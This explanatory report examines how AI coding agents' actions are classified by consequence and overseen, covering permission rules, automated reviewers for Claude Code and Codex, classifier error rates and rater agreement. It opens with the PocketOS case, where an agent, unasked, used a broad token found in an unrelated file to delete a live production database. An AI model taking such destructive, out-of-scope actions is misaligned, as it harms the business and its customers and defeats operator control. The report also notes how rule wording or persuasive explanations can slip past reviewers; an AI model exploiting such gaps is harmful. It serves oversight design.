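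### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. According to the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in staging, a test copy of the system, when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit in which the hosting provider Railway stores a customer's data.

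The agent needed a token for that and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses. The agent used it to send Railway one request, which took nine seconds.

The request contained the token, an instruction to delete a volume, and the volume's identification code. Nothing in it indicated that the volume held live data. Aquino (2026) interviewed Crane and reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the volume had the same name in staging and in production, so the name would not have helped either. An almost identical request to delete a disposable test volume would have done PocketOS very little harm, so it was facts about the surrounding systems that made this one a disaster.

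| Fact outside the command | On April 24 | A safer arrangement | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the token covered | The entire Railway account | The staging environment only | Railway refuses the request |
| When the deletion took effect | At once | After 48 hours | PocketOS cancels the deletion |
| Where the customer's backups were | In the volume the agent deleted | In separate storage | PocketOS restores recent data itself |

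Railway already applied the 48-hour delay when a person deleted a volume through its website, which made the deletion easy to undo during that time. The same deletion requested directly by software, as the agent's was, took effect immediately and was apparently permanent.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no useful limits. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, replies that narrower tokens existed but admits that the process for creating a token steered people towards the broad kind. Both sides have an interest in the answer, but they agree that a token made for web addresses could delete a live database.

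The effects soon reached the rental businesses' customers, who had never heard of PocketOS. When they arrived on Saturday morning to collect their cars, the businesses had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than thirty hours.

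On Monday, April 27, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had reported a successful recovery of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full", and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that Railway confirmed the restoration by email. Railway keeps its own disaster copies at another site, in addition to the backups that customers can see.

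On Saturday, the deletion seemed to belong in reversibility class R3. Crane believed that three months of bookings were gone, and Railway couldn't tell him whether it could recover them. By Monday it was clear that the data loss had been R2 all along, but the disruption on Saturday, when staff stood at rental counters without their bookings, could not be undone. The incident shows that the people responsible for a system may not know how reversible an action is until they have tried to reverse it. In such cases it is safer to assume the worse class, much as under R-BED an unresolved question never counts as evidence of safety.

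### Lowering the consequence by design

Consequence belongs to an action in its environment, so engineers can reduce it without making the agent any smarter. A formula in R-BED shows where their work has an effect:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given that failure) × average severity of that harm

A better model lowers the first term, while most measures available to engineers lower the other two. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a database once in every 10,000 deletions, and each mistake costs $100,000. The expected loss is $10 per deletion. If a recovery period lets people reverse 95% of the mistakes at no cost, the expected loss falls to 50 cents, even though the agent makes mistakes just as often. Srivastava rightly warns that a small expected loss doesn't make a prohibited or irreversible harm acceptable.

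Soft deletion is the clearest example of such a measure. The system hides the data and erases it only after a delay. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to requests from software, and it now delays the deletion of backups as well. Soft deletion doesn't protect against leaks, and it helps with deletions only if somebody notices before the delay ends. PocketOS noticed within minutes, but a company might take weeks to discover that an agent had deleted some old invoices.

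A staging copy lets an agent make mistakes without harming the live system, but only if the credentials the agent can reach don't also open the live system. PocketOS had a staging copy, but the agent found a credential that worked on both. Narrower credentials are the measure most likely to have stopped this deletion. Limiting the token to staging would still have let it delete the test data, when it only needed to manage web addresses. Crane wants tokens limited by operation as well as by environment.

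Spending caps limit losses of money in the same way. Srivastava's hypothetical refund agent has a limit per refund and another per day. It needs both because, with only a $100 limit per refund, a thousand mistaken refunds could cost $100,000. With a daily limit of $1,000, the company can lose at most $1,000 for each day that passes before someone notices.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how to nest such limits: a sandbox around the program, then restrictions on files and networks, then limits on the rate of requests, and finally a budget. Each layer also takes away something the agent could have used. For example, an agent that can't reach the live system can't repair it if it fails overnight. The paper's central difficulty is finding the tightest limits that still let the agent do its work.

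Another option is to replace a dangerous action with a weaker one. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes software that can turn an attempted change into a log entry that describes it, a preview of what would be different, or a draft that waits for a person's signature. Each of these records what the agent intended to do without changing the database.

It matters that these limits sit outside the model. PocketOS had written safety rules into its project settings, but by Crane's account they didn't stop the agent. R-BED therefore requires every limit on an agent's authority to work independently of the model's output.

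It is less clear whether such measures should move an action into a lower consequence class. Srivastava says they should not, because controls fail, so the class should reflect the harm possible without them. But this can go too far. If a scheme treated deleting a scratch database with a credential that opens nothing else the same as deleting the live database, people would have to review harmless deletions.

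A reasonable compromise is to base the class on what the credential can reach, which an engineer can check in advance, and to lower it for recoverability only after someone has restored the data in a test. On April 23 PocketOS could have truthfully reported that its database had backups, but a test that began by deleting the volume would have shown that this deleted the backups too.

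## How do deployed agents sort actions by consequence?

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in an hour, too many for a person to rate each one on six dimensions. The software around the agent has to decide quickly whether a call should run. Current products use three methods, often in combination: labels that developers attach to tools, fixed rules about what the agent can access, and a second model that reads the proposed action.

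Reading a file, force-pushing code and paying a supplier's invoice show how differently these methods work. Developers usually share code through git, which records each saved version as a commit. A force-push replaces the commit history in the shared copy with the agent's own. Commits missing from the agent's copy disappear from the shared one, although a colleague who still has them can restore them. Paying an invoice sends money to another company, which may be slow to return it. Most people would consider reading a file much less consequential than the other two actions.

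### Labels attached to tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A program called a server offers the tools, and the application that runs the agent, called the client, uses them. The server's developer can attach four true-or-false hints to each tool. The protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), lists the default values that apply when the developer leaves a hint out. The last three columns of the table show how a careful developer might set the hints.

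| Hint | Meaning of "true" | Default | Read a file | Force-push | Pay an invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | False | True | False | False |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite things | True | Irrelevant | True | Debatable |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Irrelevant | Usually true | False |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True | False | True | True |

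If a developer doesn't label a tool, the client should assume by default that it can destroy things and reach outside systems. This assumption is safe, but it ranks tools poorly, because an unlabelled file reader is treated as being as dangerous as an unlabelled payment tool.

The hints describe a force-push quite well when it has its own tool. But a coding agent normally force-pushes through a shell tool, which can also list a folder or wipe a disk. A hint describes the tool and not the particular call, so one label has to cover all of these actions.

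Paying the invoice would not count as destructive, because "destructive" here means deleting or overwriting, and a payment adds a record. Sample settings from Nuxt, a web-development framework, label a tool that creates a record as neither destructive nor open-world. Those labels are right for adding a note to a database, but a developer who copied them for a payment tool would make a bank transfer look equally harmless. No hint covers money, and the most useful one for payments is probably the idempotent hint, because setting it to "false" lets the client know that a second attempt could pay the supplier twice.

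The server's developer sets the hints, and nothing guarantees that they are accurate. A dishonest developer could label a tool read-only when it copies the user's files to another computer, and a careless one could get the label wrong. The specification therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

An untrusted label can still be useful when it warns of danger. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for a tool labeled destructive, even if it is also labeled read-only. This rule makes sense because a dishonest developer has plenty to gain from making a dangerous tool look safe but very little from the reverse. The rule doesn't help with a payment tool whose developer honestly thinks payments aren't destructive.

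The annotations may change. A Model Context Protocol interest group counts six proposals to alter them and is considering whether some should be set at run time.

### Rules and boundaries

A boundary on what an agent can access can stop an action that no one has labelled. By default on a developer's computer, Codex can read files, and it can edit them and run commands inside the working folder. It has no network access and must ask before going beyond these limits. It can therefore read a file without asking, but it needs approval for a force-push, which has to reach the shared copy of the code on another computer.

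If the agent pays the invoice with a script that contacts the bank, the script needs the network and would stop like the force-push. If the agent pays through a connected accounting app instead, Codex uses the tool's labels or an approval setting for that tool to decide whether to ask for approval. A payment tool with a misleading label could therefore get past the boundary too, unless someone had set it to require approval.

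The boundary works as a proxy for consequence because an agent that can't reach the network can't erase colleagues' commits or pay anyone. Some harmless actions cross it, though. Trębacz and colleagues complain about agents that stop every few minutes to ask whether they may contact google.com. Even saving a commit on the developer's own machine crosses the boundary, because Codex makes the folder where git keeps its records read-only. But the agent could overwrite a week of unsaved changes without leaving the working folder, so the boundary wouldn't stop it.

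A boundary can divide actions into more than two groups. For its own staff, OpenAI lets Codex reach expected internet destinations, requires approval for unfamiliar ones and blocks others. This is a simple way to sort actions by consequence, using the destination as a proxy for harm.

Both Codex and Claude Code also protect certain files inside folders where the agent can otherwise write. Anthropic's list for Claude Code includes the scripts that run whenever a user opens a terminal. Adding a line to one of these scripts looks like any other edit, but the computer will keep running that line long after the agent has finished. The list also includes Claude Code's own settings, which the agent could otherwise edit to give itself more freedom.

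Users of Claude Code can write rules that always allow, block or ask about certain actions. A rule that asks before any command beginning with "git push" would require a person to approve a force-push, even in auto mode. But Anthropic warns that such a rule matches the command as written. The same push written as "git -C folder push" wouldn't match, and the automated reviewer would decide instead.

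Claude Code has a few built-in rules. One prevents any allow rule from approving a deletion that Claude Code recognises as aimed at the user's home folder or the root of the disk. In auto mode, the terminal gives the user two minutes to respond, then refuses the command so that an unattended agent can move on to something else. The check also catches some less obvious commands, such as one that deletes everything under a folder named by a variable. If the variable were empty, that command would start deleting at the root of the disk. The check covers only two deletion commands, though, and other programs can delete the same folders.

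The payment service can itself set the most direct rule for the invoice. A server can mark a tool as requiring user interaction, and Claude Code will then ask the user directly, even in auto mode and even if one of their own rules allows the tool. Unlike a false read-only hint, a mistaken mark of this kind causes only an unnecessary prompt.

Organisations can also set a policy for all their agents. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers, based on impact and reversibility:

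- **Autonomous:** low-risk, reversible actions run without anyone's involvement.
- **Notify:** medium-risk actions run, and the operator is made aware of them.
- **Approve:** high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's explicit approval.

The read would probably be autonomous, and the invoice would need approval unless the company was sure of getting its money back. The force-push is harder to place. It is usually recoverable, which suggests the notify tier, but a colleague may build new work on the damaged history before anyone reads the notice. I am inclined to put it in the approve tier, but AWS lets each company define "medium-risk".

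AWS writes its action tiers in Cedar, a language for access policies, and a gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against them. The agent can't change the result by arguing for the call. AWS also recommends a fallback for when nobody answers an approval request, such as passing it to a second reviewer or taking a safe default action.

### A second model as reviewer

None of these rules can tell whether the user wanted the force-push. Claude Code's auto mode tries to find out, but only for actions that get past two cheaper filters. Anthropic describes three tiers:

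- **Tier 1** lets through tools that can't change anything, plus whatever the user's own rules allow.
- **Tier 2** lets through edits inside the project, since developers can review these with git.
- **Tier 3** sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands and outside tools.

The file read stops at the first tier, whether the file holds a recipe or a list of patients' diagnoses. The exception is the first read outside the working folders, when Claude Code asks the user whether to allow such reads. The force-push and the payment go to the classifier.

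The classifier works in two stages. The first gives only a yes-or-no answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. On Anthropic's internal traffic, adding the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but let a few additional dangerous actions through. Using two stages also saves money, because the slower reasoning runs only on the minority of actions that the first stage flags.

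Anthropic divides the default block rules into four groups. The first covers destroying data, including by force-pushing, or sending it out of the organisation. The second covers weakening security, for example by turning off logging. The third covers acting on things the agent has no basis to trust, such as code from an unfamiliar source. The fourth covers bypassing review or affecting other people, for example by changing a job the agent didn't create.

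These groups describe kinds of accident and don't rank them by severity. The list includes both mass deletion of cloud storage and amending a commit from before the session, which is much less serious. It also used to include pushing directly to the main branch, which was in the last group when Anthropic first described auto mode, but Anthropic now allows this by default in the repository where the agent is working. A company that counted blocked pushes before and after the change would see the number fall even if its agents behaved the same way.

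Anthropic's configuration guide lists the block rules in order of priority. Hard denials come first, and no user request can lift them. By default, they cover sending data out. Soft denials, which include force-pushes, come next. An exception in the settings or a user's request for the exact action can lift them. "Clean up the repo" isn't specific enough to authorize a force-push, but "force-push this branch" is.

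The force-push would do the same damage in both cases. The classifier's decision depends on consent as well as consequence, which is reasonable for deciding whether to run a command but makes dangerous commands harder to count later. The settings also have a weakness for organisations, because a developer's personal exception can override a soft denial that the company added. A company that wants an absolute ban has to use a hard denial or a separate blocking rule.

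It is harder to predict how the classifier would treat the invoice. The published list of default blocks has more than forty entries, nearly all about software work, and none mentions payments. The classifier would have to use its general instructions, which treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized. It would presumably allow the payment if the user had written "pay invoice 1047", but not if the user had written "deal with this month's post". A company that connects Claude Code to its accounts should probably write its own rule for payments.

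The classifier's inputs matter as much as its rules. In Claude Code's own requests, the classifier gets the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's tool calls other than reads. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the tools' results because they might contain hostile instructions. AWS, by contrast, shows human reviewers the agent's reasoning with every approval request. That should help them decide faster, but it also exposes them to the kind of persuasion Anthropic is trying to prevent.

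Removing the results can hide facts the classifier needs. If the agent cancels job 123 and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic has since restored a few facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier. Anthropic also added a check on whether a push's destination is public, private or trusted.

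Companies can describe the rest of their systems in plain prose, including which servers are in production. Until they do, the classifier treats any server with "prod" or "production" in its name as sensitive, a rule that would have been little help at PocketOS.

### Risk and authorization in Codex

OpenAI's Auto-review checks only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary, so it does not review a read inside the sandbox. It assigns each request a risk level and assesses how far the user has authorized the action.

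| Risk level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | The action can proceed if policy allows it |
| High | The action needs enough user authorization and no rule against it |
| Critical | The reviewer denies the action |

The force-push would probably count as high risk, since the policy covers destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. A clear request from the user could then be enough to allow it. The policy also covers leaking data, searching for credentials and persistently weakening security. A payment doesn't fit any of these four concerns very well, but the reviewer still has to give it a risk level, so there would at least be a record of that rating.

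According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer also sees relevant tool outputs, though not the agent's hidden reasoning, and can occasionally run its own read-only checks. If the agent has just listed the commits on the shared branch, the reviewer can see that two of them belong to a colleague, which Claude Code's classifier normally can't see. But this also means that hostile text in a tool's output can reach the reviewer as well as the agent.

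The agent's turn ends after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse if policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026, and in late October it began extending this to most Claude apps on those plans. Recent versions of Claude Code default to auto mode on every plan, except in organisations configured for American health-privacy law. Unattended runs instead start in Manual mode, where a call that needs approval fails unless the developer has set up a way to approve it.

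By default, Codex still leaves approvals to the user, whereas Claude Code uses an automated reviewer. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions page, recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and people using the desktop app have to enable Auto-review in its settings. However, OpenAI has made switching to Auto-review easier. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) describes a command-line option, added in August, that hands approvals to Auto-review for a session. In October, OpenAI stopped counting the reviews against the usage allowance of people who sign in with a ChatGPT account, as 凤凰网's *ChatGPT版Jev来了，一口气四连更* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains.

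OpenAI also combines rules with a reviewer in dots, its always-on agents. Users set custom rules for what a dot may do, and a separate check runs before it acts (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026).

### Cost, consistency and records

The methods differ in how much they know about an action, and the ones that know more cost more.

| Method | Context used | Cost | Consistency | Records for a later count |
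|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP hints | The developer's description of the tool | Almost nothing | Same label every time | Four values per tool |
| Rules and sandboxes | Command text, file path or destination | Little per call, but someone has to maintain them | Same result for the same wording | Approvals and denials, if logging is on |
| AWS tiers | The company's view of impact and reversibility | Staff time | Same tier, but approvers may disagree | Reviewer, reason and time |
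| Claude Code's classifier | User's messages, tool calls, project instructions | An extra model check outside the first two tiers | Can vary | Denials and usually the rule matched |
| Codex's Auto-review | Conversation, tool calls and tool outputs | An extra model check at the boundary | Can vary | Outcome, risk level, authorization and reason |

Before October, OpenAI's Auto-review could use between 2% and 10% of a subscriber's allowance. Anthropic has stopped charging for its classifier on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, but separate classifier requests still count towards usage on Enterprise and API accounts. Each check also delays the action. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes how Cursor looked for a small, fast model for its own reviewer, also called Auto-review. It reports that models which reasoned less weren't always quicker, because a confused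 model could take longer to reach a worse answer. Cursor's reviewer can open files, so it can check what a script does before the agent runs it.

A model can also give different answers to the same question. Gomes and McPeak ran their test cases repeatedly to find any that the reviewer decided inconsistently, for example by allowing an action only six times out of ten. They usually attributed the inconsistency to a vague policy or prompt, which they then tightened. Replacing the model can also change the verdict. Claude Code's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic first described it and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, so the same force-push could get a different verdict this year even if nobody had edited a rule.

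Codex's review records look the most promising for calculating oversight rates by consequence. Daniel Vaughan's *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026) lists separate fields for the risk level, from low to critical, and for the user's authorization, from unknown to high. In principle, a company could use them to count the high-risk actions that went ahead because the user had asked for them. However, the two fields may not be independent. Under one version of the reviewer's open-source policy, the reviewer had to mark an explicitly requested action as low or medium risk, so a force-push would be left out of the high-risk class if the user had asked for it.

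The records also leave out most of the agent's work, because actions that stay inside the sandbox get no risk level, and these were the great majority in OpenAI's snapshot. Codex can export a log of its approval decisions that shows whether the user or the configuration made each one. This is close to the data needed for the numerator of an oversight rate, but the export is off by default.

Claude Code lists the actions its classifier denied, usually with the name of the rule, such as "Production Deploy". A company could use this list to count blocked deployments, but to calculate the share of deployments that someone oversaw, it would also need to count the ones that ran. It could do this with a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs before each tool call and that can inspect the full command. AWS's approval log also leaves out autonomous actions, because they involve no oversight decision,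 so the company would have to count them at the gateway. It should record each call's tier when the call is made, because the policy that assigns tiers may change later.

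## How far can the consequence labels be trusted?

A company that reports how often people oversee its agents' serious actions is relying on the person or automated system that decided which actions were serious. Even careful people often disagree about that, and an automated reviewer adds its own mistakes.

### Disagreement between reviewers

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had three reviewers sort 125 coding-agent actions into safe, needing approval, or blocked. Most were deliberately hard cases, such as installing a package or deploying to a staging server. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the "cautious" reviewer called only 45 safe. The third, who cared about strict compliance, mostly agreed with the cautious reviewer.

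Overall, their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance matters because most agent actions are minor. Two reviewers who each label a random 90% of actions safe will agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa works for three or more reviewers.

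The pragmatic reviewer put 38 actions outside the safe class, and the cautious reviewer put 80 there. A company could halve the number of actions it has to account for by adopting the pragmatic standard, without changing its agents.

But Turan's reviewers were personas played by a language model, not people. Their disagreement can show that an action has more than one defensible label, but it doesn't measure how much real reviewers would disagree. The 0.52 could be too high or too low, because giving the personas different attitudes to risk probably increased their disagreement, while real people would also differ in how much they know about git or cloud servers. Turan accepts that the personas are only a proxy. Their majority label matched Turan's own 74% of the time, but Turan's labels are only one person's judgment.

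Agreement among human raters varies widely, partly because researchers asked them different questions. For *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students read 156 short scenarios and decided whether the agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on 79 of the scenarios. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.437 for the four responses and 0.543 for the simpler choice between acting and not acting.

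The three people who judged whether each of 84 agent actions in AURA-Eval was safe agreed more closely than the students did, with an alpha of 0.759. The students' labels fall short of 0.667, which Shang and colleagues use as the threshold for even tentative conclusions.

Agreement was highest among the raters with the most preparation. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), experts with training and detailed guidelines marked the harmful steps in long tasks and reached a kappa of 0.82. The panel spent more than 200 hours annotating. A written standard and some practice probably remove much of the disagreement, although the harmful steps in a purpose-built test may also be easier to spot than Turan's borderline cases.

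In *AgentBoundary* (2026), human raters scored the risk of an agent's tool calls from 0 to 3, and pairs of raters gave the same score 91.5% of the time. Counting scores one level apart as agreement raises this only to 91.7%, so raters who disagreed were nearly always at least two levels apart. They were probably disagreeing about whether the calls were harmful at all. The 91.5% is also not corrected for chance, and it would be easy to reach if most calls scored 0.

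Large gaps between grades are at least easy to detect. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026), three models grade each tool from 1 to 5, and a person reviews it if the grades are two or more levels apart. A company could do this for its own tools fairly cheaply, but the check would still miss any mistake that all three models share.

Waghmare and Sufi reviewed the draft classes in their own registry of tools, but not independently. Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The match rate therefore doesn't measure accuracy, but nearly all the changes were increases. Some ratings changed because the review took account of whether outsiders might see a change the tool made, or who would have to do the recovery.

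Many disagreements between labels don't affect an oversight rate. Waghmare and Sufi also compared their classes with the MCP hints for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, but only 61 of those differences changed whether a person would be asked for approval. Following the hints would have skipped approval for 20 tools that the registry classed as needing it, and required approval for 41 that the registry classed as not needing it. If "serious" means any action that needs approval, the other 57 differences wouldn't change which actions the company counts as serious.

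### What the labeller can see

Even a labeller with good judgment gets some labels wrong because it lacks information. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a routine command that clears old build files and recompiles the program. What the command deletes depends on a file in the project, so it may remove temporary output in one project and the source code and its history in another. A labeller that sees only the command has to label it the same way in both projects, and will be wrong in one of them.

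Wu and colleagues built 102 harmful tasks and gave each a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. A reviewing model that saw the whole conversation but not the command's effects blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. The researchers then ran each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and gave the model a short report of what had changed. With the report, it blocked the command in 84.3% of the harmful tasks and only 1.0% of the harmless twins. When the model had to predict the effects instead, it prevented about as much harm as it did with the report but still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

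In Claude Code, the same method reduced the share of harmful tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% with the built-in classifier to 6.9% with the researchers' own reviewer.

A trial run is a much more reliable basis for a label than the text of a command, but it works only if someone can discard the result. Wu and colleagues' sandbox has no network access, and a company can't try out a real bank transfer and cancel it afterward. For payments and messages, the label still has to come from what people know about the systems and recipients involved.

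The right label can also vary with the software, even when everyone knows what the action does. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then tried to recover it. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in the version of Safari they tested. All three browsers lost text in a richer editor. A registry with one class for "close a tab" will therefore be wrong for some users. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* treats adding text to a file as irreversible because its simulated drive keeps no earlier versions. That label would be too severe for a drive with a version history.

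A classifier can agree with human labels quite often while missing details such as whether a deletion is permanent. After seeing the benchmark, Pochampally wrote a crude rule based on certain words and phrases. It agreed with the students' labels on 69.1% of scenarios, more than eight of the ten models tested did. But the benchmark also has 48 pairs of scenarios designed to differ in one such detail, and the rule gave the two scenarios different labels in only nine pairs.

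Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students more often than any other model did. But in all 12 pairs that compared a high-stakes and a low-stakes version of a scenario, it acted as often in one version as in the other. An agreement score alone would not have revealed this problem, so companies should include such pairs when they test their labels.

### Error rates and their test sets

The catch rate is the share of harmful actions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer stops. In March 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Code's classifier on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier's catch rate was 83%. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex had a catch rate of 90.3% on synthetic overeager actions. A month after Anthropic's test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous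 requests and found that it missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions.

| Test set | Tested by | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | Anthropic | 17% | – |
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by staff | Anthropic | – | 0.4% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Anthropic | 5.7% | – |
| Synthetic overeager actions | Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% | – |
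| Ambiguous requests, all 253 state-changing actions | Ji and colleagues | 81.0% | – |
| Ambiguous requests, the 160 actions the classifier saw | Ji and colleagues | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The 17% is nine actions from a very small set, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the set from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes any overreach that nobody noticed.

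OpenAI used synthetic cases because its own traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Researchers can create as many of these as they want, but only for dangers someone has thought of. People can also disagree about which cases the reviewer should have caught. The reviewer caught 90.2% of a broad set of attacks that included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that it let the others through mostly because it judged them not serious enough, and that the researchers often agreed, so part of the error rate comes from disagreement about labels.

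The requests in Ji and colleagues' stress test made the user's goal clear but left open exactly what the agent should change, how far the change could reach or how risky it was. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and 36.8% of those never reached the classifier, so a better classifier would not have caught them. Of the 160 that did reach it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

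Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to a difference in workload, which seems right. Most of Anthropic's 10,000 ordinary calls were presumably far from the boundary of what the user had authorized, whereas the stress test was designed to produce actions close to it. Which figure is more relevant to a company depends on how precisely its staff write their requests.

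Anthropic has changed the classifier since then, so the 81.0% may not describe the current product. In a study published in August, Anthropic put a clearly dangerous command into each of 1,053 test sessions, and auto mode blocked 89% of the commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. The classifier missed 12% of these at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

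These tests don't exactly measure the accuracy of consequence labels, because they test decisions to block, which depend on permission as well as danger. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push. A label based only on danger would have been correct in those cases, so the classifier may recognise more than 83% of serious actions.

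Serious actions that the user authorized pose the opposite problem, because the tests count it as a success when the reviewer lets them run. A company that wants to reuse its reviewer's labels should therefore have people grade a sample of actions by consequence alone, without knowing what the user approved.

### What mislabelling does to an oversight rate

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them serious, and people review 20% of the serious ones. The classifier correctly flags 83 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 198 (2%) of the 9,900 minor actions, and people review 90% of those 198.

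| | Actions | Share reviewed | Number reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and labelled serious | 83 | 20% | 16.6 |
| Minor but labelled serious | 198 | 90% | 178.2 |
| Everything labelled serious | 281 | 69% | 194.8 |

The company would report that people oversee 69% of serious actions, when the true figure is 20%.

This classifier is right about nearly 98% of all actions, which sounds good enough. But minor actions outnumber serious ones by 99 to 1, so even a 2% error rate on the minor ones fills most of the top class with false alarms. Let q be the share of flagged actions that really are serious, S the review rate for those, and F the review rate for the false alarms. Then

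reported rate = q × S + (1 − q) × F

Here q is 83 ÷ 281, or about 30%, so the false alarms count for more than twice as much as the serious actions.

The result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, and more false alarms would make this company's oversight look better. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.4% of minor actions, as in Anthropic's test on ordinary calls, the company would report about 43%. At the stress test's rate of 31.9%, it would report 88%.

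The example assumes a large difference between the two review rates. If people reviewed false alarms and serious actions equally often, the false alarms wouldn't distort the figure. People might review false alarms more often because short, simple commands are quick to check, but they might also review them less often. If they reviewed 90% of the serious actions and 20% of the false alarms, the company would report 41%, which would make its staff look less careful than they are.

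The 17 serious actions that the classifier missed don't affect the 69%, because they are outside the class it measures. They matter more when the label triggers the review. If people review every flagged action and nothing else, the company will report 100% oversight of serious actions, although the true figure is 83%. Its records would not show the gap, because nobody had a reason to look at the other 17.

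A company can easily correct for false alarms. In this example, someone could review all 281 flagged actions, find the 83 serious ones and recalculate the rate. The 17 serious actions that were missed are much harder to find, because they are among 9,719 unflagged actions. A random sample of 500 of these would contain fewer than one serious action on average. It would be more efficient to sample heavily where serious actions are likely, such as among calls that used a production credential, and lightly everywhere else.

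### Many small payments

Even if every action is labelled correctly, the labels can miss harm that builds up over many actions. An agent that wrongly makes forty payments of €25 has spent €1,000, though no single payment looks serious.

Banks had this problem before agents existed. EU law normally requires strong customer authentication for online payments, meaning payers must prove who they are in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone. Doing this for every small purchase would be tedious, so the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) lets payment providers skip it for payments of up to €30. The exemption applies only while the payer's previous payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The European Banking Authority gives the same €30 and €100 limits for remote payments, and €50 and €150 for contactless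 ones.

The same rule could work for an agent, with a person's approval in place of the authentication. With payments of €25 and the €100 limit, the first five would go through without approval. Before the sixth, the previous payments would total €125, so someone would have to approve it. If the total reset to zero after each approval, a person would approve six of the forty payments, and the first request would come early enough to prevent most of the loss.

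Read literally, the limits cover only previous payments, so a payer who has spent exactly €100 can spend another €30 before a check. If each payment is €1, the limit on the total would allow 101 in a row, while the limit on the number would allow six. EU law requires a provider to meet only one of these limits, but a company should probably apply both to an agent, because it can make a hundred payments far faster than a person can.

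It also has to decide which payments to count together. In the European Banking Authority's *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*, a credit institution asked whether the limits apply to a whole account or to each person authorized to use it, and whether card payments and transfers count together. Companies with several agents face the same question. If ten agents each have a €100 limit, they can spend €1,000 between them before anyone is asked to approve a payment. The sensible approach is to count all ag
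payments from the same account together.

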